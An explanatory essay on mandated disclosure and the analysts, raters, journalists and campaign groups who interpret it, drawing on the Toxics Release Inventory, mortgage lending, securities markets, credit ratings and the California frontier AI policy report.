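# Information Intermediaries and Mandated Disclosure: How Analysts, Raters, Journalists and Watchdogs Turn Company Data into Pressure

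## What mandated disclosure is and what an intermediary does with it

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty on a company to publish specified information about itself or its products. Governments require it for corporate accounts, food labels, hospital safety and factory pollution, and more recently from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Few customers or citizens read what companies publish under these laws. An information intermediary is a person or organization that does read it, interprets it and passes the result to others who can act on it. Stock analysts, credit rating agencies, campaign groups, journalists and comparison websites all do this.

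A factory in Northfield, Minnesota, shows the whole process. Sheldahl, a maker of flexible circuit boards, used methylene chloride, a solvent that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had labelled a probable human carcinogen in 1985. The law required Sheldahl to report its emissions to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a national register, and it reported releasing 794,000 pounds of the solvent into the air in 1987. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a campaign group, obtained the figures for eleven carcinogens from the EPA on a diskette and ranked the factories. Sheldahl came 45th in the country and first in Minnesota. *Knowledge, Political Power and the Toxics Release Inventory* (McCullough, 1995) recounts that the St Paul newspaper printed the ranking the next day, 20 June 1989. Residents packed a meeting at the plant, formed a group and lobbied the state agency that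 had to approve the plant's permit. That November the plant's union won a contract binding Sheldahl to a timetable of cuts. The state's new permit repeated the timetable and, according to the EPA's *Case Studies*, also required the plant to stop using the solvent by 2000. Reported releases fell from 800,000 pounds in 1989 to 181,000 in 1991.

It is unclear how much of that fall the ranking caused. Sheldahl had begun looking for ways to cut the emissions in April 1988, and a month before the ranking appeared it had filed a plan with the state to reduce its use of the solvent by 90% by 1993. A company spokesman told McCullough that the accumulating health evidence had prompted the plan. Union officials and residents suspected that Sheldahl had prepared it because the figures were about to become public. They had some reason for suspicion, because the union had been arguing with the company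 about cancer since 1986 and had won only medical monitoring. Fairly clearly, though, the publicity meant that Sheldahl could no longer drop the plan.

### Raw disclosure and its audience

Sheldahl's filing was a raw disclosure, meaning the information as the company files or publishes it, before anyone has compared, scored or explained it. Raw disclosures are seldom easy to read. In the 2008 tables that EPA staff compiled from such filings, the row for one Pennsylvania strip mine is all zeros except for the number 301. A note under the table warns readers not to draw conclusions about risk, including rankings, from the figures alone.

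The audience is anyone whose reaction can harm the company: customers, investors, staff, regulators, courts and voters. Lawmakers rarely say which of these groups they have in mind, and the actual users select themselves. *Full Disclosure*, a 2007 study of eighteen disclosure policies by Fung, Graham and Weil, found that the laws specify in detail who must disclose, what and how often, but mostly describe the user as "the public".

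The same book distinguishes mandated disclosure from two similar policies. A warning label carries a conclusion that officials have already reached, such as an instruction to keep balloons away from small children. A freedom-of-information law opens government files without aiming at any particular result. Mandated disclosure supplies standardised facts about particular products or practices for a stated public purpose, but doesn't require the company to change what it does or readers to act on the facts.

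Many readers understandably skip disclosures, because they have limited time for each decision and the material is hard. Fung and colleagues cite a study in which workers understood only about 60% of the safety sheets that employers must post about hazardous chemicals. Sometimes a government solves the problem itself. Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window. Diners can understand the grade without help because a public inspector has already assessed the kitchen. When companies write their own filings and no official grades them, someone else has to interpret them.

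### The six steps

The intermediary first has to collect the filings, which used to be slow. Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, describe Scorecard, a website that the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund launched in 1998 at an initial cost of about $450,000. It merged the toxic release filings with other public databases, so visitors could rank a county's polluters by volume or toxicity in a few clicks. Reporters and campaigners had previously needed months to do this.

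Companies estimate many of the numbers they disclose, and Fung and colleagues found no systematic audit of the toxic release data. Reported pollution sometimes dropped suddenly because a company had changed its estimating method, with no matching drop in actual pollution. Intermediaries can catch some errors from outside. Silicon Valley Toxics Coalition (1999), a campaign group that mapped the filings, corrected the positions of misplaced factories and asked readers to report others. It added that a plant that misreported its location may have misreported its emissions too. That is a fair inference, but outside checks will usually miss a false figure that looks plausible.

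The intermediary must then make companies comparable, which takes judgement. Each factory files its own report, but investors and shoppers deal with whole firms, so PERI, a research institute at the University of Massachusetts, assigns each factory's emissions to its parent company and splits them equally where two companies each own half the plant. The intermediary also needs a common unit for chemicals, because a pound of one may be far more harmful than a pound of another. Poon (2020) reported on a ranking by the Environmental Integrity Project, another campaign group, that weighted each chemical by its toxicity when inhaled. One hundred polluters, fewer than 1% of those in the register, accounted for 1.8 billion of the 4.7 billion weighted tons released in 2018, or about 38%.

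A ranking compares companies with one another, but to judge whether any of them is doing badly, an intermediary needs a standard, such as a legal limit, a health benchmark, a likelihood of default or a promise the company made. Northfield had no legal limit on methylene chloride emissions, so the benchmark came from the state pollution agency, which considered long-term exposure of up to 0.006 parts per million safe for people outside the plant. A student at a local college reported that workers inside were breathing air with 50 parts per million of the solvent, and once the local paper publicised the finding, residents could compare the two figures. A standard can also clear a company. When the campaign group behind Scorecard converted pounds of emissions into estimated cancer risks, it found no significant risk from the reported air emissions of most of the nearly 6,000 factories it could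 assess, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *Website Shows Factory-By-Factory Cancer Risks In Air*. The group called the figures estimates and let any factory post its own measurements on the site.

Intermediaries publicise the result partly by timing its release and tailoring it to where people live. The NRDC released its list on the day the EPA opened the register to the public, and *USA Today* ran the top 100 plants the next morning. Scorecard asked visitors for a postcode, showed them nearby factories and offered a prewritten fax to the company's president.

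The last step is to follow up, because a company can usually wait out one bad news story. In Northfield, the union contract required quarterly tests of workers' exposure and progress meetings with the union and community groups. The residents' group kept pressing the state for faster cuts than those in the contract.

### Who does the work, and who pays

Hardly any intermediary performs all six steps, and they live off different people's money.

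| Intermediary | Steps it mostly performs | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysts | Collect, correct, compare and judge; publish mainly to clients; question managers again each quarter | The banks, brokers or investment funds that employ them |
| Credit rating agencies | Compare and judge; publish a grade and revise it later | Mostly the company that receives the rating |
| Campaign groups | Any of the six, and follow-up more than most | Foundations, members, allied organisations |
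| Journalists | Publicise; collect and judge when they investigate; follow up while interest lasts | Readers, advertisers, sometimes donors |
| Comparison sites | Collect, compare and publicise; seldom follow up | Sellers (through commissions), advertisers or subscribers |

The labels "rater" and "watchdog" can each apply to more than one type of intermediary in the table. A rater is any intermediary that issues grades, scores or ranks, so the NRDC was acting as a rater when it ranked Sheldahl 45th. A watchdog searches disclosures for broken rules or promises and publicises them. Credit rating agencies are mostly paid by the companies they rate, an arrangement called issuer-pays that creates an obvious conflict of interest. Campaign groups also rely on outside funding. The United Church of Christ commissioned the ranking that Poon described, as part of its environmental justice work, and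 the founder of Scorecard had to ask a charitable foundation for backing. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, warn that third parties may have agendas that differ from those of the people they claim to represent.

Different groups often carry out different steps. In Northfield the EPA collected the filings, the NRDC compared them, the newspapers publicised them, professors and students worked out the risks, and the union and the residents followed up. If any one of these groups is missing, the process may stop. McCullough also studied Marcus Hook, a small Pennsylvania town where the same register confirmed exceptionally high air pollution. Parents there protested about acute smells at two schools, but nobody held the local plants to account for the routine releases in their filings. McCullough attributes the difference to local people's capacity to build knowledge and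 organise. Northfield had two colleges and a union with a national safety office. The study covers only three towns, so this is a plausible interpretation rather than a test.

### Four ways it can cost the company

Customers can put pressure on a company by taking their business elsewhere. Fung and colleagues report early research in which Los Angeles restaurants with high grades gained revenue and those with a C lost it. This pressure works only when customers care about what is disclosed and can buy from someone else. The angry households in Northfield could not use it against Sheldahl because they bought nothing from the company, which sold to the car, aerospace and defence industries.

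If a bad record suggests future fines, clean-up bills or careless management, shareholders may sell and lenders may charge more, making capital more expensive for the company. Analysts and rating agencies matter most here because their readers set that price.

Companies can also face legal and political action through lawsuits, inspections, permits and new laws. Sheldahl was vulnerable mainly to this kind of action. Its plant needed an amended permit to start up a new incinerator, and the state agency postponed the decision after two local legislators intervened. Disclosure of mortgage lending has worked similarly, by giving community groups figures they could use to press banks.

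The company's own staff are also an audience. Managers dislike seeing their plant on a list of the worst, good recruits may go elsewhere, and employees have to answer to their neighbours. This damage is the hardest to measure, but companies seem to prepare for awkward questions. *What's your pollution score*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, advised readers to look up their local plants on Scorecard, inform management and draft answers for the public. Many of Sheldahl's workers lived beside the plant, and the workers used their contract talks to get the cuts in writing.

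Pressure through one of these routes can lead to pressure through another. Fung and colleagues cite several studies in which community pressure over toxic pollution led to financial pressure through the capital markets.

### A worked chain

A manager deciding whether to fix a problem has to guess at all of this in advance. Suppose a company has a bad record that it must disclose. The numbers that follow are invented. The chance that someone reads the filing is 0.5. If someone does, the chance that they interpret it correctly and get a hearing is 0.6. If they do, the chance that an audience acts is 0.4, and the loss when it acts is $50 million. The expected cost of the bad record is then

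0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × $50 million = $6 million.

A repair that costs $5 million and clears the record is worth making when the expected cost of leaving the problem alone is $6 million. If the chance that anyone reads the filing halves to 0.25, perhaps because the only reporter covering the industry has lost her job, that expected cost drops to $3 million and the repair is no longer worth making, even though the law and the filing are the same. The break-even chance is about 0.42.

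Because the calculation depends on what managers expect, a company may act before anyone has published anything about it. Sheldahl's critics believed the company had done this, and Weil and colleagues cite research showing that some chemical companies cut their pollution before the public and press responded. Such early cuts make the effect of intermediaries hard to measure, because a study that starts counting when the first news story appears will miss them.

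The same arithmetic can favour gaming, which means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure. If the company could remove the bad figure for $1 million by switching to a more favourable estimation method, and expected nobody to notice, it would save $4 million compared with making the repair.

Much of the disagreement about mandated disclosure is over which of these numbers is small. Defenders think intermediaries make it likely that filings are read and correctly interpreted, even when the public ignores them. Some critics doubt that anyone reads most filings. Others think raters read them but misjudge them, or are lenient with the companies that pay them. A third group accepts the ratings but doubts that customers, investors or voters will act on them, or that the company would lose enough to matter. The remedy depends on who is right. If the chance that an audience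 acts were 0.04 instead of 0.4, the expected cost would be only $2 million even if the filing were certain to be read and correctly interpreted, and the company would keep its $5 million.

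## The case that disclosure works because intermediaries read it

Defenders argue that a disclosure law can work if somebody competent reads the filings and the company has reason to care what that reader concludes. Fung and colleagues gave a full account of when this happens. They write that they began as sceptics but became "pragmatists" after comparing policies, because some of the laws had been costly failures and others had clearly worked.

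### The action cycle

In the action cycle model, a company publishes what the law requires. Users of the information, such as shoppers, investors or neighbours, take it into account, and some change what they do. Managers notice, work out why and alter the product or practice. If any of these steps fails, the company's behaviour stays the same.

A disclosure law succeeds only if it changes behaviour in a way that serves its purpose. Suppose a law requires nutrition labels on biscuits in order to reduce heart disease. If shoppers still choose by price and taste, the labels have had no effect. If they switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, or buy healthier biscuits but eat more of them, the labels have changed behaviour without serving the law's purpose. Fung and colleagues count the policy as a success only if diets improve.

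Users act on information only if it fits into decisions they already make. It must be worth the trouble. A hygiene grade, for example, is of little use in a town with one restaurant. Users must also be able to understand the information, and it must reach them in a usable form when they are choosing. Home buyers won't read technical reports on toxic releases, but they might glance at a figure in the estate agent's office.

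Whether managers respond to users' reactions depends on similar conditions. Residents who move away from a polluting plant cost the company nothing, so it is unlikely to respond, whereas embarrassing demonstrations and unhappy employees may get managers' attention. Timing also matters, because a car maker whose models roll over too easily may need three or four years to redesign them. Managers can also misread users' reactions. A cereal company may blame falling sales on a rival's advertising when shoppers are reacting to the sugar content on the label.

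Fung and colleagues judged how well eight American policies had entered each side's decisions:

| What the law discloses | Users' decisions | Companies' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | High, with third parties important | High |
| Restaurant hygiene grades | High | High |
| Mortgage lending | Moderate to high, with third parties important | Low day to day, high during a merger |
| Nutrition labels | High for some shoppers, low for others | Moderate |
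| Toxic releases | Low | Low to moderate |
| Workplace chemicals | Low for workers, moderate for manufacturers choosing suppliers | Low to moderate |
| Patient safety in hospitals | Low | Low to moderate |
| Plant closures | Low | Low |

These scores are three scholars' judgements rather than measurements. In the top two rows, company accounts score as well as restaurant grades even though they are among the hardest disclosures on the list to read, seemingly because brokers, analysts and fund managers read them for everyone else.

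One detail in the book points to a different explanation. When the law made chief executives sign their companies' toxic release reports, some said it had forced them to focus on their total pollution for the first time. In those companies, filing the report may itself have contributed to disclosure's effect, whether or not an outsider read it.

### Translators and advocates

According to Fung and colleagues, an official grade like the one for restaurants works when experts agree on what matters and most users want the same thing. When the science is changing or disputed, or users have different purposes, a single grade is likely to confuse people. The law then has to require detailed data that only sophisticated users can follow, and those users become "translators and advocates" for other users.

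Mortgage lending shows both roles. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, which Congress strengthened in 1989, makes American banks report their loans by the borrower's race, sex and income and by neighbourhood. Few mortgage applicants look at these figures, but community groups, economists and bank regulators used them to assemble strong evidence of racial discrimination. Advocacy groups then built public cases against particular banks and negotiated changes with them. Bank executives were most responsive when they wanted to merge with another bank, because they then had to comply with the community lending requirements of the Community Reinvestment Act. This second law made the figures matter more, because a complaint made during a merger could be expensive for the bank.

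The argument therefore has conditions, and the most basic is that an intermediary exists. Workers with a union can ask its safety representatives to explain a chemical data sheet, but more than 90% of American workplaces had no union when Fung and colleagues were writing. *Infotopia* (Fung, 2013) makes a similar point about freedom-of-information laws. Their users are typically professional journalists, advocacy groups and companies, which have a motive for wanting the documents and the skill to analyse them. Where the press lacks independence and civil society is weak, nobody is in a position to use these laws. Fung also calls for "actionability", meaning that political, social and economic institutions must let people act on what they learn.

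Intermediaries' own agendas can also skew what they report. Fung observes that journalists often search government data for waste and theft, and compares the result to a five-star rating system in which government can get only one or two stars. His point is about government, but a watchdog that depends on scandal for attention has the same reason to ignore a company's good record.

Intermediaries may also keep disclosure laws from weakening. Fung and colleagues found that disclosure systems tend to weaken with age, and that those that grew stronger had well-organised groups representing users. Weil and colleagues add that companies can help sustain a system when disclosure gives them a competitive advantage. A maker of fairly healthy food, for example, has reason to want an official label.

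### Why a few readers can be enough

The stock market is where the argument is strongest. By the early 1980s a large body of research had found that share prices absorbed public information too fast for most traders to profit from it. This was puzzling, because most traders had probably never seen the information. Two law professors, Gilson and Kraakman (1984), in *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency*, proposed four ways in which a fact can get into a price, running from the fastest to the slowest:

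- Everyone knows the fact, so every trade reflects it at once.
- The fact is public but only professionals have studied it, and their trading moves the price almost as quickly.
- A few insiders know the fact, and other traders gradually infer it from unusual movements in price or volume.
- Nobody knows the fact, but the price slowly and imperfectly combines many traders' partial guesses.

A company's annual report usually works through intermediaries who read it. If a note deep in the accounts reveals a pension deficit that makes a $10 share worth $9, a handful of funds will read the note and sell until the price falls to $9. A retired teacher who buys the share the following week pays about $9, a fair price, without having opened the report. Surveys showing that ordinary investors ignore the accounts would therefore do little to weaken this argument, although non-reading is central to the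 law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider's case against disclosure mandates.

The price also completes the other half of the action cycle. Managers can see from it whether investors have noticed the deficit, and they have reason to care because, as Fung and colleagues point out, the price determines what a company pays to raise capital, and top managers' pay often depends on it.

The professionals do have to be free and willing to trade. Someone who thinks a share is overpriced but doesn't own it has to sell short, which means borrowing the share, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. In their later essay *MOME in Hindsight*, Gilson and Kraakman cite figures showing that only about 43% of American mutual funds had charters that allowed short selling, and that only 236 of some 9,000 registered investment companies did so in the six months to April 2003. People who already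 hold a share tend to be optimistic about it, so its price may reflect bad news later than good news. In a bubble, professionals may even make more by buying ahead of the crowd than by selling short.

### Reading has to pay

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz identified a limit on how fully prices can reflect what informed traders know. In their model, these traders bid a price up when they learn that returns will be high and down when they learn that returns will be low, so others can infer some of what they know from the price. But if others could infer all of it, nobody could earn back the cost of becoming informed. Traders would stop reading, and prices would no longer reflect what they would have learned. Prices therefore have to stay wrong by enough for informed traders to recover that cost, which Gilson and Kraakman describe as an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

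A hypothetical example shows how a mandate can draw in more readers and make prices more accurate. Suppose mispriced shares in one industry offer $2 million a year in trading profits, shared equally among the funds that study the filings, and that studying them costs each fund $200,000. Ten funds can cover their costs, but an eleventh would lose money. Now a law standardises the filings and halves the cost to $100,000. Twenty funds could take part if the profits stayed at $2 million, but profits will fall as extra readers make prices more accurate. The number of funds will therefore settle between ten and twenty, and prices will be more accurate than before the law.

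On this reasoning, disclosure law can work even if no ordinary investor reads the filings, as long as it makes company information cheaper for people who read it for profit. Gilson and Kraakman argue that cheaper information reaches more traders, so the price reflects it faster. But few analysts follow small companies because there is little money in studying them, so a small company's filing is likely to get less scrutiny than the same filing from a large one.

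The work of reading disclosures includes checking them. In their original account, Gilson and Kraakman relied on what they called reputational intermediaries, the established banks, accounting firms and law firms that vouch for companies investors don't know. An auditor who checks the accounts once saves each investor from checking them separately. Analysts then use the checked figures to estimate what the company is worth.

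Twenty years later, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and HealthSouth, Gilson and Kraakman admitted that they had been naive. Managers paid in shares had strong reasons to raise the price, and some had fed the market distorted figures or lied. Accountants and banks had proved less reliable guarantors than the theory assumed. Analysts at investment banks had often acted as salesmen for the companies that hired those banks, because the banks cared more about their reputation with corporate clients than with the small investors who read their research. The two professors still thought they had described the institutions' roles correctly, but wrote that they had overestimated how well the institutions would perform them. That is a large concession, because many skilled readers can study a filing and still give a misleading verdict if their income depends on the company.

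### Where there is no price

The argument is considerably harder to make for pollution and safety records, which have no equivalent of a share price. An analyst who discovers a pension deficit can profit by quietly selling the shares, and the sale helps spread the news. But if a campaigner finds a carcinogen in a factory's filing, she achieves nothing until an editor, a union or a permit board takes an interest. She also can't easily charge for the finding, since anyone can repeat it once a newspaper has printed it, which is one reason campaign groups depend on donors.

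A share price also combines the views of people who disagree. If one fund thinks the deficit is serious and another doesn't, their trades still produce a single price. But when two campaign groups disagree about a factory, they publish separate reports, and the company can quote the more favorable one.

Managers get a much weaker signal. Fung and colleagues describe the reactions to toxic release data as dispersed among capital markets, sales, reputation and regulation, with no single source from which a company could gauge the total. A chemical company might also misread bad publicity and cut its total emissions when residents were worried only about carcinogens.

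Disclosure can work without most of the public reading the data. The closest equivalent to the professional trader is a small group that can use the law to put pressure on a company, such as the residents of Northfield when Sheldahl needed a permit, or the community groups when a bank wanted to merge. Unlike a trader, who can use the market on any working day, these groups had to wait for an opening that some other law provided.

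### The argument applied to frontier AI

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated frontier AI developers, and asked three academic leaders to propose principles for governing the technology. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), endorses no particular bill but makes much the same case for intermediaries. It argues that disclosure should often be public because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify a technology's harms, especially when governments have limited resources. It calls for developers to reveal more about where their training data comes from, how they manage safety risks, protect their models from theft and test them before release, and how people use the models afterwards.

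Proponents of disclosure expect some of the pressure to come from competition. If outsiders can see and verify each developer's safety practices, a company that falls short will attract scrutiny, which should lead to a "race to the top". They also expect pressure from the courts, since a developer with published and verified precautions would be better protected against a lawsuit than one with suspect practices. Customers can probably put less pressure on AI developers than on restaurants. Bommasani and colleagues note that individuals can't opt out of AI's effects on society once companies have deployed it widely, so someone who cancels a subscription is still exposed to the risk.

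They go further than the older theory by arguing that someone has to test the models as well as read about them. A filing can contain only what the company knows, and they doubt that developers alone can fully understand the risks of such a new technology. Thousands of people outside the company are willing to look for flaws. These evaluators have a wider range of backgrounds than a developer's own staff, and they don't depend on the developer for money.

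Developers can obstruct this work. Their terms of service often forbid safety research, which exposes researchers to bans or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour, a legal protection like the one available to people who test computer security. Bommasani and colleagues support the idea. They also want the public to know how much time and access a developer gave outside testers before a release, whether it paid them and what it forbade them to say. This request is sensible given the conflicts of interest among analysts that Gilson and Kraakman had overlooked.

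The historical evidence for this argument supports only part of it. Tobacco companies publicly cast doubt on the harms of smoking while their own research confirmed them, and oil companies did something similar with their climate models. Both cases are good evidence that companies will hide what they know about risks, but weaker evidence that publication would have led to pressure. Independent scientists published strong findings on smoking and lung cancer in the 1950s, yet the first American regulation, in 1966, required a one-line warning on the packet.

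Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency alone is insufficient and that its effects are hard to measure because they are diffuse and indirect. They also address the charge of "transparency washing", which means pursuing disclosure instead of real change. They reply that public disclosure enables governments, the media, civil society and researchers to act together, and that a concrete plan for analysing the information and basing decisions on it would make progress more likely. Such a plan would have to include funding, because although thousands of people may be willing to test AI models, most of them can't recover their costs by trading on what they find, as a fund can when it discovers a pension deficit.

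## Three rival views of mandates and intermediaries

The defenders argue that it takes a law to get facts out of a company and an intermediary to make use of them. Some critics think the law is unnecessary because markets already produce the advice people want. Others think the law works without the intermediary, or that the intermediary makes things worse.

### Markets supply advice without a mandate

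Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, a draft of their 2011 article, searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred disclosure mandates, covering everyone from mortgage lenders to dog breeders. They object specifically to lawmakers making companies give customers a standard package of information to help them choose better, a technique they say "chronically fails".

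Part of their explanation is that each form is too long and too hard, which they call the overload problem. Simplifying the form might solve that, but people would still receive far too many forms, which they call the accumulation problem. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of the pair's book of the same name, gives the example of American mortgages. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a simpler loan form that scored well in laboratory tests. But a borrower signing a real mortgage gets at least 50 forms, often totaling more than 100 pages, and no single agency has the authority to reduce the total. Each new mandate leaves people with less attention for the others.

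On this view, people want advice. They ask friends to recommend a plumber, check a seller's rating on eBay, buy *Consumer Reports* or let the insurance agent choose the policy. None of this advice requires compulsory filings, because a restaurant critic can eat the meal and eBay can compile its buyers' ratings. Ben-Shahar concludes that intermediaries are "largely substitutes for, not complements to" mandated disclosure, since people with a good adviser don't need the disclosures and the adviser can gather information without them.

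The pair's position is softer than that sentence suggests. Madison (2016), in *Health Care Quality Reporting*, notes that their book calls disclosure to intermediaries "more sensible than the present system" and allows that health insurers might make good use of hospital report cards. *Disclosure as Distribution*, a reply to their article, notes that they also accept that expert readers can make disclosure useful to everyone in some settings, including securities markets. So they agree with the defenders about annual reports but disagree about how many other markets work like the stock market.

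They have a good reason to think few do. When a fund spots a pension deficit and sells, the price becomes fairer for people who never read the accounts. But careful readers of consumer contracts may do nothing for anyone else. The cable company Comcast's small print sent disputes to arbitration unless the customer opted out in writing within 30 days. The few who noticed the clause could keep their right to sue, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that Comcast would have recovered the cost of possible lawsuits from all its customers, including those who hadn't read it.

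Opponents of mandates can also draw on economic theory. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how competition could force companies to disclose without any law. Suppose five hospitals have infection rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and patients know the five rates but not which hospital has which. If all five stay silent, patients assume each has the average rate of 3%, so the 1% and 2% hospitals gain by publishing. Patients then assume that the three silent ones average 4%, so the 3% hospital publishes too, and after that the 4% hospital. Patients can then work out the last hospital's rate even though it hasn't published.

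The argument fails if the hospitals have never measured their infection rates, if patients can't trust what they publish, or if patients don't notice who has stayed silent. The main reply is that some facts become public only because a law compels their disclosure. Customers can't judge a factory's annual emissions the way a critic judges a wine by tasting it. In *Framing Rules*, a paper on environmental law, Karkkainen reports that the first filings to the Toxics Release Inventory shocked both regulators and company officers. Many said they had had no idea how much toxic pollution there was, because nobody had asked before. Even a cleverer or better-paid adviser couldn't have found those figures.

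Hospitals are a less clear-cut case. Madison accepts that private raters can work without the public reports, since they can survey doctors, use databases of insurance claims or ask hospitals for figures. But some private sites cover only a subset of hospitals or a single type of care, and their measures can contradict one another. A Massachusetts commission found that the state's health care providers were reporting more than 400 quality measures to different bodies. The federal government pays for so much care that it can get figures from a wide range of hospitals and present them in one format. A legal duty to report also binds hospitals with bad infection rates, which could turn down a private survey.

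In another reply, *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, Craswell (2013) agrees with "roughly 85%" of what Ben-Shahar and Schneider say, but objects that they never defend a standard of success. He separates two aims of disclosure laws. Static disclosure helps buyers choose among existing products, so it succeeds if their beliefs become more accurate. Dynamic disclosure gives sellers a reason to improve their products, so it succeeds if average quality on the market rises. If a label prompts manufacturers to take fat out of salad dressing, even shoppers who never read it eat less fat, but the label would look like a failure in a survey of what shoppers understood.

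Most of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence concerns what customers read and understand, so it bears mainly on the static aim. They touched on the other aim in their draft, which observed that Los Angeles restaurants had tried to raise their hygiene grades. That would help even diners who ignored the grades. By the time they wrote the book, they doubted this benefit too. According to *Too Much Information*, the Cato Institute's review of the book, they cited research in New York and San Diego that found no discernible health benefit from such grades.

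They argue convincingly against forms aimed at individual customers, but their case against registers of facts that only the company can measure is weak. It also leaves open whether anyone has to interpret those facts once they exist.

### Disclosure acts on the company directly

In *Information as Environmental Regulation* (2001), an article about the Toxics Release Inventory, Karkkainen, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, described a mechanism that doesn't depend on an interpreter. It starts from a problem he calls an information bottleneck in the later *Framing Rules*. Before an American regulator can restrict a pollutant, it has to learn how each industry produces the pollutant and what each could do about it, and then be ready to defend its reasoning in court. The companies already know most of this but have good reason to keep quiet. Of the some 82,000 synthetic chemicals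 the EPA listed in commerce, only a small fraction had been through even rudimentary toxicity screening.

The register shifts that work to the factory. Managers have to measure or estimate their releases, and every plant reports in the same units on the same form, so a manager can compare her plant with a competitor's. If the competitor makes the same product and releases a third as much, she knows a cleaner process exists. The regulator knows it too, and Karkkainen notes that agencies have used the data to set priorities for rules and enforcement. The manager therefore has reason to act before an inspector visits, and before any campaign group or newspaper has done anything.

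Other researchers have found signs of the same process. Tomar (2022) stresses comparison with peers in explaining why American factories cut greenhouse gas emissions by 7.9% after they had to report them. Comparison may matter even when an intermediary is involved. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) argue that a rated company may respond more when more of its peers are rated, and that unrated companies may react too.

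A disclosure law can also work by making disclosure unpleasant. California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn anyone they expose to a listed carcinogen or reproductive toxin. A factory can't easily tell who is breathing its emissions or whether a jury would think its warning adequate, and it risks penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. It doesn't have to warn anyone if the exposure poses no significant risk, so companies wanted the state to set official thresholds that they could get below. Karkkainen reports that they volunteered so much data that regulators set thresholds for nearly 300 chemicals within a few months. A factory that cuts its emissions below the threshold to avoid giving a warning reduces its neighbours' exposure without their having to read anything.

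This is a serious challenge to the defenders because it explains the same facts with fewer actors. If a company cuts its pollution after a disclosure law takes effect, a newspaper's ranking may not have contributed to the cut.

The main reply is that fear of regulators and bad publicity may itself depend on intermediaries. Under Proposition 65, private citizens can sue over a missing warning, so the threat comes partly from watchdogs looking for violations. The idea that publicity restrains companies automatically long predates both laws. Kwoka and Dupey, in *Targeted Transparency as Regulation*, recall that Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, argued in 1913 that making bankers publish their fees would regulate them without further rules. But a banker who expects nobody to notice a high fee has little reason to lower it.

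A disclosure mandate also needs a reason to make the figures public. Madison observes that hospitals can learn from their own results and from those of the best performers, but that this depends mostly on measurement and private reporting. If measuring and comparing were enough, a law could require companies to file in confidence and provide each with an anonymous table of its peers' figures. A public register would work better than such a law only if an outside audience adds something.

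Raw figures can also lead managers to cut the wrong chemical, because the register lists pounds without adjusting for toxicity. Suppose a plant can afford to eliminate either 10,000 pounds of a mild solvent or 20 pounds of a chemical a thousand times as toxic. Cutting the solvent lowers the published total far more, but cutting the other chemical does twice as much good, because its 20 pounds are as toxic as 20,000 pounds of solvent. A manager with a competent chemist may see this without help, but one who is trying to lower the total may not until somebody publishes a ranking weighted by toxicity.

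Karkkainen accepts that outsiders matter. He lists community organisations, shareholders and academics among the register's users, and credits the register with setting off "a host of regulatory, social, and market pressures". He doesn't go as far as claiming that intermediaries are dispensable, though the mechanism he describes is the best support for that claim.

### The intermediary does harm

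The critics discussed so far treat intermediaries as unnecessary. Harsher critics think intermediaries can mislead the people who rely on them or damage the organisations they judge.

The law professor John Coffee argued in *Understanding Enron* (2002), and later in the book *Gatekeepers* (2006), that concern for reputation doesn't always keep auditors, analysts and other gatekeepers honest. Gatekeepers is his term for professionals who vouch for a company to investors. In theory, no single client's fee is worth a gatekeeper's reputation. Yet Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, approved the company's accounts even though the $52 million Enron paid it in 2000 was well under 1% of its worldwide revenue. The scandal destroyed Andersen.

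Coffee argues that during the 1990s gatekeepers came to have more to gain and less to lose from going along with their clients. Court rulings and a 1995 statute made it harder for investors to sue gatekeepers, so the expected cost of approving bad accounts fell. Audit firms had also begun selling consulting to the companies they audited. This gave them more reason to keep clients happy, and it gave clients a discreet way to punish them, since cutting a consulting budget attracts less attention than sacking an auditor. The interests of the firm and its staff also diverged. Enron provided a tiny part of Andersen's income but most of the work of the partner in charge of the account. Coffee adds that investors pay little attention to gatekeepers in a rising market, so a good reputation is worth less.

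This claim is more specific than Gilson and Kraakman's admission that they had been naive about such firms. It implies that how honest a gatekeeper is may change from one decade to the next, depending on what it sells and who can sue it. It also suggests a remedy, and Coffee proposed increasing gatekeepers' legal liability. His argument applies much less to campaign groups or newspapers that take no money from the companies they cover, although these have biases of their own.

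Frank Partnoy, another law professor, argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) that rating agencies no longer relied on a reputation for accuracy to make money. Since the 1930s American regulators had written ratings into their rules, for example by using them to limit which bonds a bank could hold. From the 1970s they recognised only a handful of agencies for many of these purposes. Partnoy calls a good rating a regulatory licence because it allowed investors to buy bonds that the rules would otherwise have barred them from holding.

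Suppose a company wants to borrow $100 million. With an approved grade, it can sell its bonds to banks and insurers at 5% interest. Without one, it has to find buyers who face fewer restrictions, and they want 6%. The grade saves the company $1 million a year, so it would willingly pay $200,000 for the rating even if every investor privately considered the rating worthless. An officially recognized agency can therefore keep its customers despite repeated errors, while a more accurate competitor without that recognition can't offer them the same saving.

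Partnoy's opponents can point out that John Moody was selling bond ratings to investors by 1909, decades before any regulator required them, so the information must once have been worth buying, though this doesn't show that it still is. A better reply is that governments create the licence and can withdraw it, as Congress tried to do in 2010 when it told federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. Most raters have no such licence, so Partnoy's argument is mainly a warning to lawmakers considering giving a private score legal force, since doing so may remove the rater's reason to be accurate.

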